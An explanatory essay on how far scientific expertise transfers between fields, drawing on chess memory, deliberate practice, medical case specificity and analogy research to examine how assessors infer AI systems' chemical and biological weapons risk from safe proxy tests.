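# How far scientific expertise transfers between fields, in people and in AI systems

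## What do "expertise" and "transfer" mean, and why do weapons assessments depend on them?

Expertise is reliably superior performance on the representative tasks of a field, and transfer is the effect of learning one thing on the learning or performance of another. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, mainly because schools and employers want training in one setting to be useful in another. More recently, both ideas have become important to people who assess AI systems for danger, because nobody can freely test work towards a biological or chemical weapon. Assessors can test an AI system's research in a harmless science as often as necessary, but they then have to decide how much they can infer from the results about the dangerous work.

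### The inference at stake

The AI developer Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its newest model had solved two open problems in black hole physics. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version had described two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic judged that this earlier model had reached the lower threshold, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which requires a model to functionally replace "rare expert talent". Anthropic regards such talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. RAND, a research organisation, likewise holds that the need for specialised expertise keeps nonexperts from misusing advanced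 biological tools, and that AI agents may erode this barrier.

Whether the black-hole result should change anyone's mind about the higher threshold depends on how well research skill transfers between sciences. An assessor who argues that the model must be close to replacing a weapons specialist because it does excellent research in physics is assuming that a system with excellent research skill in one science will have it in the others. A reassuring argument needs a similar assumption. A developer that releases its model because it is weak on a safe biology test is relying on a link between that test and the dangerous work.

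Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, discuss this link directly. They recommend that researchers use safe "proxy" tasks, because directly measuring someone's ability to develop a biological weapon raises obvious ethical and security concerns. They also warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance in the real world. The quantity they want to predict is uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from AI help, compared with people who have only other resources such as the internet. They express it as a ratio:

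U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a value of 5 means people perform five times as well with it. If a novice could achieve nothing alone, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of a new capability. Uplift depends on both the person and the model, so an assessor has to consider what the person can already do as well as what the model can do.

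To make proxies more trustworthy, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers score tasks on several dimensions and calculate how similar any two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict performance on other tasks within a set range of similarity before researchers extended the findings further. Vaccaro and colleagues give an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of adequate prediction. This is a modest standard, since a proxy could meet it and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores unexplained. Researchers can validate a proxy only against tasks that are safe enough to run, so even with better statistics they would still have to extrapolate from those tasks to weapons work.

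### Expertise and its domain

A domain is a body of subject matter with its own facts, methods and typical problems, such as memory research or virology. It can be much smaller than a university department. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson gave a problem about memory to two groups of psychology professors with similar publication records. One group had done much of its research on memory. The other came from social and developmental psychology and had done little or no work on memory. Schunn and Anderson call the first group domain experts, meaning scientists working in their own research area, and the second group task experts, meaning equally trained scientists working outside their area.

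Scientific skills differ in how widely they apply. Schunn and Anderson's example of a narrow skill is calibrating a particular instrument. Multiple regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, is useful in a number of fields. Knowing how to avoid confounded variables, which change together so that the experimenter cannot tell which of them caused the result, is useful in every science. A skill that is useful in most sciences is called domain-general, and "general research skill" is a loose name for a collection of such skills.

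The definition of expertise refers to performance because factual knowledge, though easier to test, can be a poor substitute. The US National Academies' *How Experts Differ from Novices* describes a comparison between historians and gifted high-school seniors. On a test of facts about the American Revolution, several students outscored several historians, because many of the historians specialised in other periods or places and knew only a third of the answers. But the historians were far better at making sense of conflicting historical documents, whether they specialised in America, Asia or the Middle Ages. The National Academies conclude that experts differ from novices in having extensive, organised knowledge, including knowledge of when a fact or method applies.

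### Near and far transfer

A technician who knows how to use one brand of microscope will probably learn another brand quickly. This is near transfer, which is transfer to a closely related task. Far transfer is transfer to a task that shares little with the training. An example would be a geometry course making someone a better judge of legal arguments, though it's uncertain whether this happens. Transfer can also be negative, when old habits make a new task harder. Researchers often measure transfer as the percentage of learning time saved. If people normally need 10 hours to learn a task, and people with earlier training in something else need 7, the earlier training saved 30%.

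However, researchers have used "far" to mean very different things. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that this is why a century of research had not settled whether far transfer occurs. They proposed nine dimensions for describing any case of transfer. Three concern what transfers (the content), and six concern how the situation where it is used differs from the one where it was learned (the context). The table applies them to an invented case. In a course on plant growth, a student learns to change only one condition at a time. Four years later, at an observatory, she uses the same principle to find out why a telescope's camera is producing blurred images.

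| Dimension | What it describes | The student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill (content) | Whether the skill is a fixed procedure or a broad principle | A broad principle |
| Performance change (content) | Whether the person becomes faster, becomes more accurate or takes a better approach | A better approach |
| Memory demands (content) | Whether someone prompts the person to use the skill | No prompt: she must recall it and see that it applies |
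| Knowledge domain (context) | Distance between the subjects | Far: botany to optics |
| Physical context | Distance between the places | Far: greenhouse to observatory |
| Temporal context | Time between learning and use | Far: four years |
| Functional context | Difference in purpose | Fairly far: a grade, then a repair |
| Social context | Whether the person works alone or with others | Fairly near: a lab partner, then a small team |
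| Modality | Form of the activity, such as writing, speech or handling objects | Near: hands-on work both times |

The case is far on some dimensions and near on others, and a different study of "far transfer" could have the reverse pattern. Barnett and Ceci therefore consider it misguided to estimate one overall figure for far transfer. They consider the evidence for transfer substantial under some conditions, but say that for many important questions nobody has tested the critical conditions. The problem of definition persisted. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational research from 2003 to 2009 in which studies of transfer often did not define it.

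Some of the dimensions are useful for AI systems too. Elapsed time matters little for a model whose stored knowledge stays fixed after training, but knowledge domain and modality matter a great deal. Laboratory work on a pathogen differs greatly from a written physics problem in both. A written virology exam is closer to the laboratory work in domain, but not in modality.

### Identical elements

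In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that counted against a belief once held by many educators, that learning Latin and geometry strengthened the mind in general. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess, and became much more accurate. When they were then tested on other areas, all but one of them improved more on shapes like those in the training than on different shapes.

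Some of the improvement did spread, which Thorndike and Woodworth attributed to memories and habits that were part of both tasks. A person might estimate a triangle's area by comparing it with a familiar rectangle of 49 square centimetres. Someone who had noticed a tendency to guess too low could correct for it with any shape. This explanation became the theory of identical elements, which holds that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share components.

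The weak point was the word "element", because the reasoning becomes circular if researchers first observe transfer and then infer that the tasks must have had elements in common, as the US National Academies point out in *Transfer*. Mark Singley and John Anderson dealt with this in the 1980s by listing the elements beforehand. They wrote 107 rules, each pairing a condition with an action, that together could simulate a person using three different text editors. Some rules applied to all three editors, some to two, and the rest to only one. They expected people to learn a second editor faster if they had already learned more of its rules, and the results strongly supported this.

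Two of the programs were line editors, and the third was a screen editor. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, notes that the shared rules predicted only 33% transfer between the line editors and the screen editor, while the people in the experiment showed 62%. He suggests that Singley and Anderson's rules were too large. In his theory, the true elements of a skill are much smaller steps, such as moving or comparing a single piece of information. Many of these steps are the same whatever the subject, so tasks that look quite different can share more elements and show more transfer than the larger rules would predict.

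A small invented example shows both how the counting works and how much depends on the counter. One researcher wants to know whether storage temperature changes the acidity of vinegar. She measures acidity by titration, which means adding a measured amount of base until an indicator changes colour. Another researcher wants to know whether light changes the growth of bean seedlings. Their tasks might break down like this:

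- Components of both tasks: change one condition and hold the others fixed; keep a comparison sample under normal conditions; repeat each measurement; fit a line to the results.
- Components of the titration alone: fill the burette (a graduated glass tube with a tap) without trapping air; slow the drops near the end; recognise the faint colour that marks the end point; convert volume into acidity.
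- Components of the seedling study alone: sow at the right depth; water evenly; spot fungal disease early; measure a stem without damaging it.

The seedling study has eight components, and the chemist already has four of them, so the overlap is 50%. But Singley and Anderson also took into account how often people used each rule. If the seedling study uses each shared component 5 times and each plant-handling component 45 times, the shared components make up 20 of 200 uses, or 10%. Someone could also count the four shared components as a single skill, "run a controlled experiment", which would make the unweighted overlap one in five, or 20%. The overlap between the same two tasks therefore depends on how the components are divided and weighted. Anyone who says that weapons work is "mostly ordinary science" has made a count of this kind, usually without stating the units.

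Even an agreed percentage would not settle the question, because some components are indispensable. If the chemist misses the fungus and the seedlings die, her experiment yields nothing, however well she designed it. A shared skill may also be unusable without knowledge of the domain. Schunn and Anderson mention the rule of thumb that scientists should investigate surprising results. The rule seems general, but scientists need to know the domain to have the expectations that make a result surprising.

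Two experiments in the National Academies chapter on transfer illustrate that outward resemblance is also an unreliable guide to shared elements. In one, people practised "alphabet arithmetic" (A + 2 = C) with ten letters for twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems each. At first, each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to their response time, and by the end it added 45. When they switched to ten new letters, they slowed almost to their original pace. The task was the same, but they had apparently come to rely on remembered answers, which didn't help with new letters. In the other experiment, bilingual speakers repeated a sentence in English or German until they could say it as fast as possible. They could then say it just as quickly in the other language, though this required entirely different mouth movements. They were already well practised in pronouncing both languages,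 and the two versions had the same meaning.

### Knowledge in words and knowledge in practice

Psychologists also distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which a person shows by doing something. Learning often turns declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge. A new driver rehearses the instructions for changing gear (clutch down, foot off the accelerator, move the lever), while an experienced driver changes gear without being aware of the steps. Procedural knowledge can be surprisingly specific. The National Academies report that people who had trained to recognise correct flight paths became better at recognising them but no better at producing them. Multiple-choice tests, which measure whether people can recognise a correct answer, may therefore be a poor guide to practical ability.

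The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge is slightly different. Explicit knowledge is available in words, diagrams or formulas. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, or that nobody easily can, and people mostly learn it by doing or from one another. The same knowledge can be procedural for a person and explicit for the field. For example, an experienced chemist may fill a burette automatically, while a manual describes every movement.

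Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has yet made the effort to write it down. Learning to tell male chicks from female ones was thought to take many hours of visual training. Then, as the National Academies recount, two researchers gave novices written instructions on where to look and whether the critical feature should be convex, concave or flat, and the novices matched the experts at judging photographs. A working chick-sexer must also know how to pick up the bird, which the instructions did not cover.

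The makers of AI tests face the same difficulty. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares several tests of dangerous biological ability. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of textbook-style multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative, partly because its questions target tacit knowledge. Yet a written test can capture only the part of tacit knowledge that can be put into questions and marked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance across a whole procedure in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials. A later section examines how much unwritten skill has mattered in real weapons programmes.

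### How developers train a language model

A language model is an AI system that developers train first on very large amounts of text and then on carrying out tasks. In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. The text covers every science and includes textbooks, papers and laboratory protocols. The second stage is post-training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, describes pre-training on a general-purpose collection of data, followed by post-training on various tasks, tool use and demonstrations of when to refuse a request. Developers now do much of post-training by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

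Reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can score an attempt in seconds, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests. It is much harder when scoring an attempt means waiting a week to see whether a cell culture survives. As a result, a language model trained on text about every science gets intensive, scored practice in only some kinds of work. Its training data includes tacit laboratory knowledge only where people left some record of it.

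## How does an expert become skilled, and why is the skill narrow?

Human experts get most of their practice on particular kinds of problem, usually over many years. Psychologists have studied the effects of this practice most closely in chess, because serious players have numerical ratings and researchers can give the same position to players of any strength.

### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. As the National Academies recount, the masters considered better moves than the weaker players. De Groot had expected them to consider more moves and look further ahead, but he found no clear difference in either.

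*Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) describes how de Groot also tested the players' memories. De Groot showed them an unfamiliar position from a master's game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on another board. The grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after looking for 5 seconds or less. The weakest player, still a strong amateur, managed about 50%.

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) added boards with randomly placed pieces to test whether a good general memory could explain this result. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner looked at each position for 5 seconds. The table shows the average number of pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt. The figures for random boards are approximate.

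| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Middle-game pieces placed at random | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

On random boards the master did no better than the beginner, so his general memory was evidently ordinary. He also did not depend on remembering whole games. In a further test with nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, he recognised the games that four of them came from, and he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those positions and 79% in the other five.

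Chess masters recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do. Textbooks came to report that a master's advantage disappears completely on such boards, even though Chase and Simon had tested only one master, who was not very active in chess at the time. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected thirteen experiments that had used random boards and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage was too small for most of the experiments to detect individually. On chess's Elo rating scale, masters score roughly 2,200 to 2,400 and strong amateurs 1,800 to 2,000. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from a real position and about one more from a random board.

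The same pattern appears in other fields. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined results from 28 groups of people, including musicians, programmers and athletes, who tried to remember scrambled material from their own field. Expertise correlated with recall at 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished. (A correlation of 0 means two measures are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.) Experts therefore keep a modest advantage with meaningless material from their field, and any explanation of their memory has to account for it.

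### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon reasoned that because short-term memory can hold only a handful of items at once, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups. They called these groups chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit, such as a castled king behind its usual row of pawns.

The theory describes what happens during the 5 seconds, and afterwards, in four steps:

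1. The player looks at part of the board and matches it against stored patterns. In computer versions of the theory, this works like a rapid game of twenty questions: is there a white king here, is there a pawn in front of it, and so on. Each question takes about a hundredth of a second.
2. The player puts a label for the matching chunk into short-term memory. The pieces themselves remain in long-term memory, so a chunk of five pieces takes up no more space than a chunk of one.
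3. The player repeats this with other parts of the board until short-term memory is full.
4. To rebuild the position, the player takes each label in turn and retrieves the pieces that belong to it.

If this is correct, players should put pieces down in bursts, with a pause before each new chunk. To test this, Chase and Simon filmed the players' hands. They also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, assuming that a player would take in one chunk at each glance. Players seldom left more than 2 seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, but the gap averaged about 3 seconds when they looked back at the position between pieces. For the memory test, Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of 2 seconds or more as the boundary between chunks.

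Chunks also help explain why masters play well. According to the theory, a player learns which moves tend to work when a certain pattern is on the board, so recognising the pattern brings a good move to mind. This would account for de Groot's finding that masters think of better moves than weaker players without searching further ahead.

The theory also accounts for the small advantage on random boards. Some familiar patterns turn up by chance when the pieces are shuffled, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulation, recall of random boards improved slowly as the program learned more chunks from real games. The masters in their experiments put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, which suggests that the advantage does not come from guessing more often.

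Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster knows range from 10,000 to 100,000. Researchers often cite 50,000, which is about how many words a competent English speaker knows. According to the theory, learning one chunk takes about 8 seconds. At that rate, a player who never forgot any could learn 50,000 in about 111 hours, yet chess players typically need around a decade to reach the top. Gobet attributes the difference to how much players must learn besides chunks, including moves, plans and the links that connect them all.

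Other experiments exposed a more serious problem with the idea that players keep the labels only in short-term memory, where a distraction should wipe them out. In 1976 the psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even analysing a different chess position did little harm. Players could also look at four or five boards in a row, for a few seconds each, and then rebuild all of them fairly well, which takes more chunks than short-term memory can hold.

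In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) proposed a revised theory to deal with this. When a player has studied a certain type of position many times, a large chunk can develop into a template. A template has a fixed core of pieces that are nearly always in the same place, and slots for whatever varies from game to game. One slot might record where a particular bishop stands, and another might hold a plan of attack. Slots develop where the player has repeatedly met the same kind of variation, such as different pieces on one square.

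Templates make memorising faster because filling a slot takes less than a second, while learning a new chunk takes 8 seconds. A master who recognises the type of position can fill in the details and remember the whole board under a single label, so five boards would need only five labels. Gobet and Simon trained one player to associate each board with the name of a famous player, and he eventually recalled up to nine positions, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly.

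The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that experts use strategic ideas as well as patterns, and that these ideas can apply to boards with no visible pattern in common. This is compatible with template theory, which already connects patterns to plans. But strategic ideas alone can't explain experts' advantage on random boards, where there is no strategy to understand.

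### Why the patterns do not help elsewhere

A chunk is useful only when it matches what the expert sees. In Gobet and Simon's *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (1996), players recalled positions less well when they saw them in mirror image, even though every piece still stood in the same relation to its neighbours. Gobet and Simon concluded that a chunk represents particular pieces on particular squares. Since mirroring the board weakens a master's recall, the same chunks are unlikely to help with a task in another field, such as chemical analysis.

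Skill is also uneven within chess. Strong players specialise in certain openings, which are the sequences of moves that begin a game. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, gave expert players positions from openings they played and openings they did not. With familiar openings, players remembered positions and solved problems about as well as people one standard deviation above them in general chess skill. They also considered fewer lines of play, and followed them further, than they did with unfamiliar openings. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, say that a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would play only at the level of a master. That is still far better than an ordinary player, so much of the skill carries over to nearby problems.

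Outside chess, the advantage largely disappears. The National Academies describe experiments in which 10- and 11-year-olds who played chess remembered more chess pieces than college students who did not, but the students were better at remembering strings of numbers. *The Role of Deliberate Practice* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) reviewed studies of experts in several fields and found that their memory for material from outside their field was no better than other people's. It also found that athletes and other experts who reacted quickly in their own field had ordinary scores on general tests of speed.

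In the terms of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, chunks are elements that a chess game and a chemistry experiment do not share. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, argue on these grounds that expert knowledge should rarely transfer to distant fields. (The next section looks at whether chess lessons nonetheless improve children's schoolwork.)

However, chess may make expertise look narrower than it usually is, because its patterns are so concrete. According to the National Academies, physicists sort textbook problems by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy, whereas beginners group all the ramp problems together. Physicists also recognise that a boat in a current and an aircraft in a headwind are the same relative-velocity problem. This kind of knowledge applies to many situations that look different, but all of them are still physics problems.

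Experts may also have general abilities that are useful in many fields. Gobet and Simon wrote in 1996 that the few existing studies had not found chess players to be superior in such abilities. With more studies available, Sala and Gobet found in 2017 that chess players scored half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability. They think people with higher scores are probably more inclined to take up chess and do well at it. If so, a chess master might also learn chemistry faster than average, but the reason would be an ability the master had before learning chess.

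### Deliberate practice

Long experience does not necessarily produce expertise. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer describe a group of typesetters who had been in the job for around ten years. When their employer introduced a bonus for better performance, they improved by between 58% and 97% within 20 weeks.

According to Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, people who want to keep improving need to make an effort to improve, work on tasks that suit what they already know, find out immediately how well they did, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses each person's errors and chooses exercises to correct them. They used the term "deliberate practice" for the exercises a teacher sets for a student to work on between lessons.

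Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised alone in each year of their lives. By the age of 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours, those rated as good about 7,800, and the least accomplished group about 4,600. The researchers concluded that practice could largely explain differences between performers, and that innate talent played no important role, apart from height and body size in some sports.

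The best violinists had practised for an average of 10,000 hours by one particular age, and the writer Malcolm Gladwell turned that figure into a "10,000-hour rule" that anyone needs that much practice to become an expert. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) points out that there was never evidence for a fixed number of hours, and that 25,000 would be a better estimate for winners of international piano competitions. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violin study and found that practice had a substantial but smaller effect, and that hours of practice did not distinguish the best violinists from the good ones.

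*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested the claim more broadly by combining 88 studies of about 11,000 people to estimate how much of the variation in their performance was associated with differences in hours of practice. The researchers later corrected some of their figures, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the revised results.

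| Field | Variation explained by practice (2014) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

These percentages describe differences between people, not how much practice improves any individual. Everyone in a chess club might need thousands of hours of practice to become good, yet hours could still be a poor guide to who is best. In one study of chess players in Buenos Aires, those who became masters had needed from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours.

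Practice explained more of the variation in performance in predictable activities, such as running (24%), than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%). Scientific research is presumably closer to the unpredictable end, but the meta-analysis offers little direct evidence about it. Its result for professions is based on only seven comparisons, covering 321 people.

Ericsson objected that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice at all. For one study of athletes, he and Harwell point out, Macnamara and colleagues had counted hours spent watching the sport on television. Some of the education studies counted attendance at lectures. Ericsson and Harwell distinguish four kinds of activity:

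- Deliberate practice, in which a qualified teacher sets individual goals and the learner gets immediate feedback and tries again.
- Purposeful practice, in which people work alone on particular weaknesses without regular guidance from a teacher.
- Structured practice, such as a team training session that a coach has not tailored to each player.
- Naïve practice, which includes playing for fun and simply doing one's job.

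Ericsson and Harwell excluded studies that did not measure deliberate or purposeful practice, or that lacked a sound measure of performance. In the remaining studies, practice explained 29% of the variation in performance. The figure rose to 61% when they corrected for measurement error, since people cannot accurately remember how much they practised many years ago. This correction depends heavily on how unreliable we assume those memories are.

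Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had changed the standard. In an earlier commentary, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice and some he had co-written. They also argued that he had been inconsistent about whether a teacher must design the practice. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, denied this and quoted the 1993 paper in support.

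Ericsson is right that an hour in a lecture and an hour correcting a specific fault should not count equally. But his strict definition of deliberate practice leaves very little evidence about scientists. Few of them have a teacher who sets daily exercises and corrects the results immediately, so much of a scientist's working life would count as naïve practice. On either side's account, years spent in a field are a poor measure of expertise.

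The disagreement over how far practice explains who becomes an expert does not affect the finding that the resulting skill is narrow. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a college student practised remembering random digits for more than 200 hours and increased his span from 7 digits to 79 by relating groups of digits to things he already knew, such as running times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could remember about six.

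### Doctors and their cases

Medicine is closer to scientific research than chess is, because doctors have to gather evidence and decide between explanations. In the 1970s many medical educators regarded diagnosis as a general skill that a good doctor could apply to any patient. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka set out to describe this skill in their 1978 book *Medical Problem Solving*. They had actors play patients and watched experienced doctors try to diagnose them. Only some of these doctors had a reputation among their colleagues as outstanding diagnosticians.

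Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found that nearly all the doctors thought of a few possible diagnoses very early in the conversation, then asked questions to test them. The outstanding diagnosticians did not use a noticeably different method. A doctor who did well with one patient often did badly with the next. In this and later studies, the correlation between doctors' scores on any two cases was commonly between 0.1 and 0.3. This finding became known as case specificity, meaning that success on one problem only weakly predicts success on another in the same field.

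The study involved only a couple of dozen doctors and a few cases. All the doctors were experienced, and correlations tend to be lower in a group of similar people. Had the group included first-year students, the doctors would have beaten them on almost every case, which would have raised the correlations. But researchers found similar inconsistency in many later examinations of students and doctors.

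One explanation is that doctors rely on knowledge of particular diseases and patients, and each doctor has seen a different selection. Henk Schmidt, Geoffrey Norman and Henny Boshuizen set out a theory of this kind in 1990. In their account, medical knowledge changes form as a doctor gains experience:

1. Students first learn how the body works and explain symptoms by long chains of cause and effect. For example, bacteria from a dirty needle enter the blood, the immune system reacts, and the patient develops a fever and chills.
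2. With practice, they compress the chain into a single concept, such as sepsis, and no longer need to think through every step.
3. As they see patients, they build up illness scripts. A script for a disease covers the people who tend to get it, what goes wrong in the body, and the signs and symptoms that follow.
4. They also remember individual patients, and often diagnose a new patient by noticing a resemblance to an old one.

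Experts keep the earlier forms of knowledge. A doctor who meets a puzzling case can go back to reasoning from biology. When Boshuizen and Schmidt asked people to think aloud about a patient with an inflamed pancreas, experienced doctors mentioned less of the underlying biology than advanced students did. But when asked to explain the case afterwards, the same doctors showed a deeper knowledge of the biology.

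Unlike the experts in the chess experiments, experienced doctors often remember fewer details of a written case than advanced medical students do. Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute this to the doctors' compressing the details into a few concepts as they read. The students' advantage disappeared when Schmidt and Boshuizen gave everyone very little time to read.

Lee Brooks, Norman and Scott Allen used photographs of skin diseases to test how much remembered cases matter in diagnosis. Doctors were better at diagnosing a new photograph if they had recently seen a similar-looking example of the same disease. An example that looked different helped less, although the doctors could have learned the same general rule from it. Like chess players, who do best in the openings they have played, doctors do best with diseases they have seen, and general diagnostic skill does not fully make up for missing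 experience.

Researchers disagree about how much of the inconsistency between cases this can explain. Some of it must be measurement error. A score on one case depends on a few questions, and the doctor may misread one of them, make a lucky guess or meet an unusually strict examiner. Errors like these make any two scores look less closely related than the underlying abilities really are. There is a standard formula for estimating the true relationship:

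true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

An observed correlation of 0.2 between doctors' scores on two cases could mean that their ability varies a lot from case to case, or mostly that the scores are unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each case score has a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation is 0.4, and doctors' ability does vary a lot between cases. If each has a reliability of only 0.25, the true correlation is 0.8, and a doctor who is good at one case is usually good at the other.

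Two studies tried to separate these possibilities by looking at tests with several questions on each case or topic. If doctors' knowledge of each subject were the main cause of inconsistency, a doctor who got one question about a case right should usually get the others right too. In *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), Norman, Georges Bordage and colleagues examined results from a Canadian licensing examination and found that most of the inconsistency was between questions on the same case. In 2010 Valérie Dory, Robert Gagnon and Bernard Charlin studied the answers of 227 trainee general practitioners to 159 questions and similarly found that differences between topics mattered less than differences between individual questions.

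These results count against the simple idea that each doctor knows some diseases and not others, but they do not show that the remaining variation in performance is random error. A trainee may get a question about asthma wrong because of a specific gap in his knowledge, in which case he would get it wrong again tomorrow, or because he ticked the wrong box. Researchers would have to ask people the same questions more than once to tell these causes apart. Examinations normally include each question only once, so it remains uncertain how much of case specificity is due to specific knowledge and how much to chance.

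### How many problems does a fair test need?

An examiner can deal with both causes by setting more cases. A doctor's score on one case has a part that reflects general ability in the field and a part that is peculiar to that case, whether through specific knowledge or luck. Averaging over several cases leaves the general part unchanged, while the peculiar parts tend to cancel out. If scores on any two cases correlate at r, general ability accounts for a share r of the variation in a single score, and the remaining share is 1 − r. Averaging n cases reduces that remainder to (1 − r)/n. The reliability of the average is therefore r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/n), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

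reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2 between cases, five cases give a reliability of (5 × 0.2) / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1 / 1.8, or 0.56. Sixteen cases give 3.2 / 4, or 0.8, which examiners often take as the minimum for important decisions. The table also shows how often the higher scorer of two people is really the more able, assuming that ability and errors both follow the usual bell curve. A coin toss would pick the more able person 50% of the time.

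| Number of cases | Reliability | Chance that the higher scorer is more able |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 36 | 0.90 | 90% |

The number of cases an examination needs depends heavily on how strongly scores on different cases correlate. Ten cases are enough for a reliability of 0.8 if the correlation is 0.3, but it takes 36 if the correlation is 0.1. At 20 minutes per case, the examination would take a little over three hours with the higher correlation and twelve hours with the lower one. When testing time is limited, covering more topics briefly is usually better than asking many questions about a few, as Dory, Gagnon and Charlin found with their trainees.

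The same reasoning applies to judging a scientist or an AI system by a handful of problems. One brilliant solution or one bad failure is weak evidence of ability across a field. Well-known successes are especially poor evidence, since people usually hear about them only because they were successes. The figure of 0.2 comes from doctors, and an assessor would need to measure the equivalent for AI models, which can also give inconsistent answers to similar questions.

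More problems help only if they are a fair sample of the field being tested. Sixteen cases of heart disease may reliably measure a doctor's skill in cardiology, but an examiner would learn little from them about how the same doctor would treat a skin disease. Similarly, an assessor can use hundreds of problems to measure an AI system's ability in a harmless science very precisely without learning how closely that ability correlates with ability in weapons work.

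## Does training in one subject improve performance in another?

The patterns a chess master learns don't help in chemistry because they don't occur there. Many other tasks from different fields do share a method or a type of solution, but psychologists have found that people who learn it in one setting often don't use it in another, even when they learned it a few minutes earlier and still remember it well.

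### Knowing a solution and not thinking of it

Many of these experiments use a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this without help.

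In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story, then a problem with the same solution. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads leading to it will blow up if a large force uses them. He splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together.

In one experiment, students memorised this story and two unrelated ones, took a short break, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 15 students who got no hint that the stories were relevant, 3 (20%) found the solution. Another 12 were told that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how, and 11 of them (92%) found it. Both groups had remembered the fortress story equally well, so the students without the hint had the knowledge they needed, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories.

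These groups were small, but the pattern held in other experiments. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give typical success rates of about 10% without a story, 30% with one, and 75% after a hint.

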